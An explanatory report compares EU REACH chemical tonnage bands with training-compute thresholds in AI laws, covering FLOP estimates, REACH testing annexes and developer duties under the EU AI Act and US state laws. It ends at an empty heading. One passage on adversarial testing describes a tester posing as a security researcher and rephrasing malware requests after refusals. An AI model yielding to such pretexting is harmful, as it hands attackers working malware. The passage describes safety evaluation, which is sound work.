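# REACH tonnage bands as a model for compute-threshold duties on AI developers

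## What tonnage bands and compute thresholds are

REACH is the European Union's general law on industrial chemicals. It requires firms that make or import a substance to give the authorities data on its effects on people and the environment, and the minimum data required rises with the number of tonnes a firm makes or imports each year. Several laws on artificial intelligence now use a measure of size in a similar way, attaching testing, reporting or safety duties to AI models trained with more than a stated amount of computation.

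### Registration under REACH

REACH, which stands for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, is set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). The aims in Article 1 include a high level of protection for health and the environment, the free circulation of substances within the EU market, and more competitiveness and innovation. The article also makes firms that manufacture, import or use chemicals responsible for ensuring that those chemicals do no harm, so a manufacturer must give the authorities data about a substance even if they have not shown that it is dangerous.

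REACH applies that principle through registration. Under Article 5, headed "No data, no market", nobody may make a substance in the EU, or import it, at one tonne or more a year without registering it first, unless an exemption applies. Firms register with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki, whose *Guidance on registration* (2021) lays out the steps. A firm first asks ECHA whether anyone has already registered the same substance, so that the firms can share studies instead of repeating them on animals. It then gathers all the existing information on the substance, whatever the tonnage, and compares this with the minimum the law requires for its volume. If something is missing, the firm may have to commission new tests. The firm puts the findings in a dossier, together with the substance's uses and guidance on handling it safely. It may start production or import only once it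 has a registration number.

Under REACH, a "substance" is a chemical element or compound, such as formaldehyde or methanol. Paint is a mixture of substances, so companies do not register the paint itself. An importer of paint registers each ingredient that reaches one tonne a year, but a paint maker that buys registered ingredients inside the EU and blends them registers nothing. Polymers and waste are exempt from registration, as are substances to the extent that they are used in medicines or food. Between 2010 and 2018, ECHA phased in registration for chemicals that were on the market before REACH.

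Tonnage bands are based on the volume per registrant per calendar year. A registrant is the manufacturer or importer that registers the substance, or an EU representative that a foreign producer appoints to do so. A company that makes the same substance at two plants adds the two outputs together, but subsidiaries that are separate legal entities each register their own quantity. A firm's minimum requirements therefore do not depend on the total amount of the substance on the market. If two unrelated firms each make 60 tonnes a year, each counts as a 60-tonne producer, even though 120 tonnes reach the market.

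Not every tonne counts toward a company's tonnage band. In ECHA's example, a company makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide in a year, of which 70 tonnes go into medicines and 50 into a mixture. Medicines have their own legislation, so the company registers the substance as if it made 50 tonnes.

The tonnage bands are four ranges of volume that set the minimum data a firm must submit on a substance: 1 to 10 tonnes, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 tonnes or more. A firm that reaches exactly 10 tonnes is in the second band. Each band requires all the studies from the bands below it, plus others. A firm that makes two tonnes but already owns an expensive study of the substance must submit that study too, even though its band doesn't require it.

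### Hazard, exposure and risk

Chemicals regulation distinguishes between hazard, exposure and risk. Hazard is the capacity to do harm, exposure is how much contact people or the environment have with the source of that harm, and risk depends on both. Many drain cleaners, for example, contain sodium hydroxide, a strong alkali that burns skin and can cause blindness. This hazard is the same wherever the bottle is kept, but the risk is small when the bottle is sealed on a high shelf, where it exposes nobody, and serious when it is open on a kitchen floor where a toddler is playing.

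*Information requirements for the technical dossier for registration*, a 2007 explainer from the French research organisation CNRS, describes exposure by its route, frequency and duration, which affect the evidence a firm must provide. For example, studies of long-term repeated doses may not be needed where people are exposed to a substance only at work, on a few days a month and under good control.

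Tonnage can serve as a rough guide to exposure, though it measures neither exposure nor hazard directly. Sodium hydroxide is no more corrosive when a factory makes a thousand tonnes of it instead of one, but more people probably handle it. How well tonnage tracks exposure depends on where the substance goes. REACH partly allows for this by separately counting intermediates, which are substances that a factory uses up in making other substances, provided that they are kept under strictly controlled conditions. In ECHA's example, a company makes 2,300 tonnes of a substance and uses 1,700 of them in this way. Only the other 600 tonnes determine its band, so it owes the data for 100 to 1,000 tonnes rather than for the top band.

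### Training compute

The AI laws instead count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A modern AI model consists largely of a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer trains the model by running data through it and gradually changing the parameters to improve its outputs. For a language model, the data are mostly text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the basic task is to predict the next token.

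Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Computers usually store numbers with a fractional part in floating-point format, and adding or multiplying two such numbers is one FLOP. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, uses a slightly wider definition, "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

This total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference with an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. One Nvidia A100, a chip that developers use for training, can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The EU's threshold for the most capable models is 10^25 FLOP. By simple division, reaching it in a week would take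 about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

Chips run below their peak speed in practice, so a developer who estimates compute from hardware has to allow for that. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's worked examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With the chips averaging half their peak of 300 trillion operations a second, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

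The other route needs no knowledge of the hardware. For large language models with a dense design, which means that every parameter takes part in processing every token, the guidelines give this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. The approximation leaves out some work that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, but this is negligible in a large model.

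Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so putting its full parameter count into the formula would overstate the compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the same formula to a range of open models and, for mixture-of-experts models, counts only the parameters active for each token.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient worked example because Meta published the inputs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) its Llama Team describes a dense model with 405 billion trainable parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. So:

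6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25, though this confirms the arithmetic more than the formula, since Meta may well have used the formula too. The figure is nearly four times the EU's threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that a developer believes to be accurate to within 30%, and even if this one were 30% too high, the true figure would be about 2.7 × 10^25, still well over the threshold. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because Meta's figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large amount of text, while the EU's count also includes later training that adds to the model's abilities.

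Two smaller models illustrate how the formula's result depends on its two inputs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the figures for GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, and *UberWeb* gives those for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens | Against the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
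| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | about 1/32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | about 1/27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |

GPT-3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, yet the smaller model took slightly more computation to train, because Alibaba trained it on 120 times as much text. The Commission counts it as an advantage that training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, so a regulator can set one threshold instead of two.

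### A number in place of the danger

Regulators want to know whether a model could do serious harm. That is hard to measure, so training compute, the number of operations used to train the model, serves as a proxy because it is easy to measure. A minimum driving age works in the same way. Officials can check a person's age on a document but have no such way to check their judgement, so the law sets a minimum age, and people accept that this will keep some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and let some reckless adults drive.

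The EU's lawmakers describe training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" in *Recital 111* of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that comes before the binding articles, and ask for benchmarks to supplement it. The binding rule is *Article 51*. Both texts are on the AI Act Service Desk, the EU's official site for the text of the law. In the version of 27 July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which classes it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce the risks.

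The Commission's guidelines use a lower marker, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model which generates language is general-purpose, meaning it can do a wide range of tasks. But a model can exceed the marker without being general-purpose. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the marker, purely to turn speech into text. If transcribing is all it can do well, the Commission does not treat it as general-purpose. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, also expect that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, and would use it as an "initial filter" to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

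Tonnage is a proxy in the same sense. Under both the chemicals law and the AI law, a regulator has to decide how much evidence a firm owes before the danger has been measured. The missing toxicity studies are what the chemical's registrant has to supply, and an AI developer may not have finished training the model, let alone tested it. The regulator therefore takes a quantity that the firm can count or forecast, tonnes a year for chemicals and operations for AI, and attaches heavier duties to larger amounts. The firm then produces the evidence, largely at its own expense. The two laws were written separately, and lawmakers do not draw this analogy in Recital 111. The analogy is also imperfect, since tonnes measure how much of a product a firm makes or imports, whereas FLOP measure what went into creating it.

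The report next describes three views of this design. The first is that size is the right way to sort firms because it is the only thing anyone can check early and cheaply. The second is that duties should depend on what a substance or model can do, or on how people use it, whatever its size. The third is a middle position that keeps size as the default but makes exceptions where there is already reason to suspect a particular danger. The report then covers the points that divide these views: what each number measures and how well it predicts risk, what the evidence costs, whether firms declare lower volumes to avoid testing, and who can move a threshold once it is out of date.

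## What REACH requires at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes

Annexes VII to X of REACH list the minimum data for the four tonnage bands. According to reachonline.eu's *Article 12*, an unofficial copy of the REACH provision, a firm that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a substance a year must supply the data in Annex VII. From 10 tonnes, it must also supply the data in Annex VIII. From 100 tonnes, it must also propose tests to meet Annex IX, and from 1,000 tonnes it must do the same for Annex X.

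The European Commission has amended these annexes several times since 2006. The latest consolidated text, which incorporates all the amendments, dates from 23 October 2025. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The REACH Regulation*, a web page last updated in March 2026, lists no later changes.

### How the annexes work

In the August 2023 consolidation of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), each of the four annexes has two columns. Column 1 lists the standard studies, and column 2 gives the conditions under which a firm may omit a study, replace it, supply it at another stage or adapt it. For example, a firm need not measure the boiling point of a gas or run a skin test on a strong acid. A firm that relies on column 2 must cite the rule and give its reasons in the dossier. Column 2 can also add work, since some worrying results bring forward a study from a higher band.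 Annex XI gives further general grounds for omitting a test, such as good data on a chemical with a similar structure.

Because the requirements accumulate, a firm at 150 tonnes works through Annexes VII, VIII and IX in turn. Before any new test, it must assess existing information, including records of people's past exposure and computer predictions based on the substance's structure. Annex VI allows new tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. This limit covers rats, rabbits and fish, but not water fleas or earthworms.

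### From 1 tonne

Annex VII begins with 14 physical and chemical properties, none of which requires animal testing. Some, such as explosiveness and flammability, are hazards in themselves. Others help predict where the substance will end up. A liquid with a high vapour pressure evaporates easily, so people may breathe it in. The partition coefficient compares how much of a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, with how much dissolves in water. Chemists usually give it as a base-10 logarithm, log Kow, so a value of 3 means the concentration in octanol is 1,000 times that in water. Substances with high values tend to collect in body fat.

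Most of the health studies at this level use cells or tissue in a laboratory. They show whether the substance burns or irritates the skin and eyes, and whether it is likely to cause skin allergies. The allergy tests check whether the substance binds to skin proteins, inflames skin cells and activates immune cells called dendritic cells, which are three steps in the development of an allergy. A firm may test on mice only if these methods do not suit the substance or give an unclear result.

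The bacterial mutation test, often called the Ames test, checks whether a substance damages genes. Laboratories use bacteria that can't make a nutrient they need because one of their genes is defective. They expose the bacteria to the substance on a dish with almost none of the nutrient, then count the colonies that grow. Only bacteria in which a new mutation has undone the defect can keep multiplying, so a much higher count than on an untreated dish suggests that the substance causes mutations.

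The acute oral toxicity test is the only standard study in Annex VII that normally requires vertebrate animals. Laboratory staff give the animals, usually rats, a single dose by mouth and watch for signs of poisoning.

For the environment, Annex VII requires a short-term test on invertebrates, preferably the water flea *Daphnia*, and a test of whether the substance slows algal growth. The *Daphnia* test usually lasts two days. A third study, on "ready biodegradability", shows whether microbes break the substance down quickly.

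Firms in the 1–10 tonne band also give a short description of exposure. They state whether users are industrial, professional or consumer, whether people are likely to swallow, touch or breathe in the substance, and whether contact is accidental, occasional or continuous. For substances that were on the market before REACH, firms in this band need only report physical and chemical properties, unless the substance meets certain warning criteria.

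### From 10 tonnes

Annex VIII adds the first studies of repeated exposure. In the 28-day study, male and female animals of one species receive the substance daily, and pathologists then examine their organs. The main result is the highest dose at which they find no harmful effect, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL).

The reproductive screening study, preferably done in rats, covers fertility and early development. Males and females receive the substance before and during mating, and the females keep receiving it through pregnancy until shortly after birth. The laboratory records whether the animals mate successfully, how many young they have and whether the young survive. One version, OECD test guideline 422, combines the screening with a repeated-dose study, so a firm can get both sets of results from the same animals.

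Annex VIII also requires a test for chromosome damage in mammalian cells, in addition to the bacterial mutation test. Bacteria do not package their DNA as mammals do, so they are a poor guide to whether a substance breaks chromosomes. If neither test finds damage, the firm must add a test for gene mutations in mammalian cells. It must also provide acute toxicity data for a second route of exposure, through the skin or the lungs, unless an exception applies. Finally, it must assess how the body absorbs, changes and excretes the substance, normally using data already available.

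The environmental additions include a short-term test on fish, which usually lasts four days, and a test of whether the substance harms the microbes that clean water in a sewage works. reachonline.eu's *Annex VIII*, a copy of the 2006 wording, also lists studies of how fast the substance reacts with water and how strongly it sticks to soil or sediment. Both studies remained in the annex after the 2021 and 2022 amendments.

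The 10-tonne threshold also brings in the chemical safety report, under Article 14. In this document the firm uses the results of its studies to work out a level of exposure that should not harm people, the derived no-effect level or DNEL, and a similar concentration for the environment. If the substance meets the criteria for certain hazards, the firm must also estimate exposure in each use and compare the two:

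risk ratio = estimated exposure ÷ no-effect level

Suppose the no-effect level for a vapour is 0.5 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and workers filling drums are exposed to 0.8. The ratio of exposure to the no-effect level is 1.6, so the firm can't claim the task is safe. If better ventilation cuts the exposure to 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.8 and the firm can describe the task as adequately controlled, provided that users have the ventilation. Below 10 tonnes, the law requires hazard data and a rough description of exposure, but doesn't require the firm to compare them in this way.

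### From 100 tonnes

To fill a data gap under Annexes VII and VIII, a firm runs the study and submits the results. Under Annexes IX and X, it first submits a testing proposal with a timetable and waits for ECHA's decision. Studies under these two annexes are among those that use the most animals and money, so it makes sense to check them before they begin. Under Article 40, ECHA can approve the proposal, change the conditions of the test or reject it. If the test would use vertebrates, ECHA first publishes the proposal and asks others for relevant data, since an existing study could make the new one unnecessary.

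At 100 tonnes, the main repeated-dose study becomes the 90-day study, which uses male and female rodents (reachonline.eu's *Annex IX*, another copy of the 2006 text). It works much like the 28-day study, but it lasts roughly a tenth of a laboratory rat's life, so it can reveal harm that builds up slowly.

A prenatal developmental toxicity study tests whether a substance harms the foetus. The laboratory gives the substance to pregnant rats or rabbits and, shortly before they would give birth, examines the foetuses for deaths, slow growth and malformations. The screening study from the band below isn't enough to establish this, because it mainly measures the number and condition of the young after birth.

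In the larger extended one-generation study, parent animals receive the substance from before mating until their young are weaned, and the young then receive it into adulthood. The laboratory can see whether exposure in the womb or early life affects, for example, sexual development. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/477* (2022), a firm at 100 tonnes has to propose this study only if earlier results show damage to reproductive organs or raise other concerns about reproduction. The basic design stops with these offspring, but under specific conditions the firm must breed another generation from them or add groups of young animals to examine the nervous or immune system.

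If any of the cell or bacterial tests found worrying damage to genes or chromosomes, Annex IX also requires a study to check whether the same damage occurs in live mammals. If it does, the next step is to examine the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, where damage could pass to the next generation.

The standard aquatic toxicity tests change from short-term to long-term ones, which can detect harm over weeks from concentrations too low to kill anything in four days. A short-term test mainly shows how much of the substance kills or immobilises an animal within days. The long-term *Daphnia* test, which usually lasts three weeks, also shows whether the animals have fewer young, which can shrink a population even when no adult dies. For fish, the firm can choose between a test that follows them from the egg through early life and one that measures the growth of juveniles.

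Annex IX also covers what happens to the substance in the environment. If microbes do not readily break it down, the firm may have to study how it degrades in surface water, soil and sediment, and what it turns into. Another study measures whether the substance builds up in aquatic species, preferably fish. Annex IX also requires short-term tests on soil invertebrates, microbes and plants, unless the substance is unlikely to reach soil. It adds only three physical and chemical properties: viscosity, the tendency to split into ions in water and, where it matters, stability in organic solvents.

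### From 1,000 tonnes

At the top band, the extended one-generation study becomes a standard requirement, whether or not earlier studies raised concerns. A prenatal developmental study in a second species also becomes standard, so a firm that tested rats now proposes a test on rabbits. The second study can reveal harm that did not appear in the first species. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of children around 1960, produces similar defects in rabbits but mostly not in rats.

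Much of the rest of Annex X is conditional. The 2006 wording of *Annex X* on reachonline.eu does not automatically require a cancer study, even at 1,000 tonnes. The firm may propose one, or ECHA may require one, if two conditions hold. First, the substance must have widespread uses that release it, or people must have frequent or long-term exposure to it. Second, there must be evidence pointing towards cancer, such as suspected mutagenicity or abnormal tissue growth in a repeated-dose study. Similar rules apply to repeated-dose studies of 12 months or more, based on how often and how long people are exposed to the substance and on signs that shorter studies missed something.

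The environmental studies in Annex X include long-term tests on soil invertebrates, plants and organisms that live in sediment. Whether a firm has to propose them depends largely on its chemical safety assessment, the analysis behind the safety report. Annex X also lists a study on birds, but firms should consider carefully whether it is needed, because there is usually a lot of data on mammals by this stage.

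The table below sets out what each band adds. A dagger (†) marks studies that normally use vertebrates.

| Subject | From 1 tonne | From 10 tonnes | From 100 tonnes | From 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and chemical properties | 14 properties | – | Viscosity, splitting into ions, stability in solvents | – |
| Skin, eyes and allergy | Cell, tissue and chemical tests | Skin or eye test on animals only if these fall short† | – | – |
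| Mutations | Bacteria | Mammalian cells | Live mammals, if an earlier test is positive† | Second study in live mammals, in some cases† |
| Single dose | By mouth† | Second route† | – | – |
| Repeated doses | – | 28 days† | 90 days† | 12 months or more, in some cases† |
| Reproduction and development | – | Screening study† | Prenatal study, one species†; extended one-generation study if there are concerns† | Prenatal study, second species†; extended one-generation study as standard† |
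| Cancer | – | – | – | In some cases† |
| Life in water | *Daphnia* and algae, short-term | Fish, short-term†; sewage microbes | *Daphnia*, long-term; fish, long-term† | – |
| Soil, sediment and birds | – | – | Soil life, short-term | Soil and sediment life, long-term; birds†, in some cases |
| Breakdown and build-up | Ready biodegradability | Reaction with water, sticking to soil | Breakdown outdoors, build-up in fish† | Further studies if needed |
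| How the firm fills a gap | Runs the study | Runs the study; adds a chemical safety report | Proposes the test to ECHA | Proposes the test to ECHA |

### The amendments of 2021 and 2022

A toxicity study can miss a hazard simply because the animals received too little of the substance. Since 8 January 2022, when *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* began to apply, all four annexes have therefore required doses high enough to identify hazards. If the substance's properties limit the dose, the firm must justify its choice.

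The Commission also tightened the rules for omitting studies. Previously, a firm could cite a low log Kow to skip the study of build-up in fish. But some substances build up without dissolving in fat. PFOS, a persistent chemical once common in stain repellents, binds to proteins in the blood and liver instead. A low log Kow now justifies skipping the study on its own only if the substance's tendency to build up depends solely on how well it dissolves in fat.

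Another rule moved from a footnote in Annex XI into the main text. A firm that wants to omit a study because exposure is low needs a suitable no-effect level. A level from a 28-day study does not justify omitting the 90-day study, and one from a reproductive screening study does not justify omitting the prenatal or extended one-generation study. This limits how far a firm can use data from a lower band to avoid tests in a higher one.

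The same regulation removed the 28-day study from Annex IX, where it had appeared a second time. It also changed the exception in Annex VIII. Under the 2006 wording, a firm could omit the 28-day study if a reliable study of 90 days or longer was available. Now the firm only needs to have proposed one. This spares animals from a shorter study when a longer one is planned, but for a time there may be no repeated-dose results.

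Regulation 2022/477, which applied from 14 October 2022, mostly clarified existing duties. It specified which mutation studies must follow a positive result, named preferred species for several reproductive studies, and made explicit that the prenatal study in Annex X needs a second species. It strengthened the wording on long-term aquatic tests for poorly soluble substances, whose toxicity a short test may miss. It also removed the test on embryos and newly hatched fish as an option for long-term fish testing, for animal welfare reasons. The European Commission acknowledged that some firms might have to update their dossiers as a result. Neither regulation changed the four tonnages.

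### A substance that grows from 8 to 1,100 tonnes

A hypothetical firm invents a liquid that stops water-based paint from drying too quickly. The substance is new to the EU market. It barely evaporates, dissolves well in water and has a log Kow of 1, but microbes break it down slowly. In this example, nobody else has registered it and every test result is reassuring.

In its first year the firm makes 8 tonnes, so it must provide all the information in Annex VII. It measures the substance's physical and chemical properties, though column 2 lets it skip a few. It can skip particle size because the substance is a liquid, and explosiveness because the molecule has no chemical groups associated with explosions. It also needs the laboratory tests on skin, eyes and allergy, the bacterial mutation test, the acute oral study, and the tests on *Daphnia*, algae and biodegradability. The firm briefly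 describes the uses and likely exposure, but doesn't need to submit a chemical safety report.

In the second year, output rises to 12 tonnes. Article 12(2) applies as soon as the firm reaches the next threshold, so it can't wait for the annual total. At a steady rate, the firm makes its tenth tonne around the end of October. It must then immediately tell ECHA what additional information it needs for the new band. ECHA tells the firm about any relevant studies that other registrants hold, much as it does before a first registration.

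Here there are no existing studies to share, so the firm has to fill the gaps in Annex VIII itself. It can combine the 28-day study and the reproductive screening in a single study on rats. It also runs two further mutation tests on mammalian cells, the short-term fish test, the sewage microbe test and the studies of how the substance reacts with water and sticks to soil. It can omit the acute skin exposure test because the oral test found no toxicity and there is no sign that skin contact would harm the rest of the body. It also writes its first chemical safety report. After that, increasing its volume from 12 tonnes to 99 would not trigger any more standard studies.

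In the third year the firm makes 120 tonnes. When it reaches 100, it must again tell ECHA immediately what information it needs, but this time it must wait for ECHA's approval before starting the new vertebrate studies. It proposes a 90-day study, a prenatal study in rats and long-term tests on *Daphnia* and fish. It also proposes to study how the substance breaks down outdoors, because microbes break it down slowly. If sewage sludge carries the substance onto farmland, the firm adds short-term tests on soil organisms. The extended one-generation study is not yet due, because the earlier results showed no sign of reproductive harm. The firm omits the study of build-up in fish because the substance has a low log Kow, but the 2021 change requires it to explain why that value is a reliable guide for this substance.

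In the fourth year the firm makes 1,100 tonnes, and it must again inform ECHA when it reaches 1,000. It must now propose a prenatal study in rabbits and the extended one-generation study, even though its earlier results were clean. It also updates its chemical safety assessment to decide whether to propose long-term tests on soil and sediment organisms. It does not need a cancer study, because no earlier test showed any sign of cancer.

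Article 12(2) sets no deadline for the studies themselves. For the tests in Annexes IX and X, ECHA sets one when it approves the proposal. Until the results arrive, the firm may keep selling the substance but must record interim safety measures in its chemical safety report.

A competitor that began with 1,100 tonnes in its first year would have to meet the requirements of the same four annexes, but it could omit the 28-day study by proposing the 90-day one, and the reproductive screening by proposing the prenatal study. That would use fewer animals overall. But the competitor could put 1,100 tonnes on the market without any repeated-dose results, whereas the firm that grew slowly had four weeks of them soon after it reached 12 tonnes.

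## What AI laws require above a compute threshold

The AI laws have fewer thresholds than REACH. The EU has two, at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP of training compute. California, New York and Illinois each have one, at 10^26 FLOP. So did Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Law | Training compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23, if the model generates language, images or video | Indicative only, since July 2025 |
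| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |

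Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American thresholds. By the formula for dense models, a model trained on the same amount of text would need just over a trillion parameters, about 2.6 times as many as Llama, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### From 10^23 FLOP in the EU

The 10^23 marker is only a guide. If a model is general-purpose, Article 53 applies once the developer places it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), placing a model on the market includes giving it away free in the course of business, and normally includes building it into the developer's own product.

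*Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists four main duties under Article 53. The developer must write technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request. It must give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the training data, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

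The technical documentation must describe how the developer tested the model and what the results were, but Article 53 doesn't set a minimum amount of testing. A developer that tested only how well its model translates and answers exam questions would report those results, and would not have to test whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

### From 10^25 FLOP in the EU

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk given alongside Article 55 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely, harming health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

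Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers have to reserve computing capacity in advance, so they can often predict the total compute before training ends. If a developer commits enough chips in March for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that will finish in August, it already knows that the model will pass the threshold, so its two weeks start in March. A chemical firm, by contrast, can wait to notify until it reaches the next tonnage band.

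A developer whose model is above the compute threshold must meet all the duties in Article 53 and four more in Article 55, unless it successfully argues that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes this exception in *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The first duty is to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. For example, a tester might claim to be a security researcher and ask for working malware, then rephrase the request each time the model refuses. The developer must document these tests, and Annex XI of the AI Act requires a detailed description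 of the evaluation methods and results.

The second duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development. The third is to track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. The last is to protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards.

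Article 55 mentions standardised protocols but does not name any. Its second paragraph, as reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, lets a developer rely on a code of practice until a harmonised European standard exists. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

Independent experts drafted the current code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers who sign the code write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. The code gives examples of evaluation methods for developers to choose from, such as question sets, red-teaming and trials comparing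 people working with and without the model. It also requires outside evaluators in many cases.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A developer that does not sign must still do the evaluations, but it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers. It can demand documents (Article 91). It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access (Article 92). It can order a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article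 101).

Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

These powers matter partly because developers calculate their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed ways to monitor AI chips and found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of verifying the figures. The Commission can ask for the calculation and the records behind it, but it may not notice a developer that never notifies it. Chemical firms also declare their own tonnage, but inspectors can compare those figures with a factory's sales and customs records.

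### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes them in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) as following the same template. All three apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both integer and floating-point operations count toward the threshold, including those used in any later training by the developer.

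These laws mainly address "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

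Every developer above the 10^26-operation threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The basic report contains the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use, but no safety test results.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which the laws call large frontier developers, must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments made under the framework and their results. Large developers must also send the state a summary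 of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A large developer must also follow its own framework, so its commitments become legally binding. If a developer's framework says it will repeat its biological weapons tests after every major update, it breaks the law by skipping them. A competitor whose framework contains no such commitment can legally skip the same tests. Developers can change their frameworks, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

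The laws also require developers to report incidents. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe that one has happened. All three states allow only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow, and the theft of a frontier model's parameters does not count if nobody is hurt. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report a serious security breach of this kind within five days, whether or not anyone is injured.

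New York and Illinois have a rule that resembles REACH's "No data, no market". Under § 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the firm's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it is closer to a company registration than to a REACH dossier, which includes safety data. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

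For most other violations, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. For a company with billions in revenue, they are small compared with the EU's turnover-based fines.

Federal policy could still change how these laws work. The law firm Skadden notes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Under the Illinois law, a developer could meet its state duties by following future federal rules that are at least as strict, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

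### The audit in Illinois

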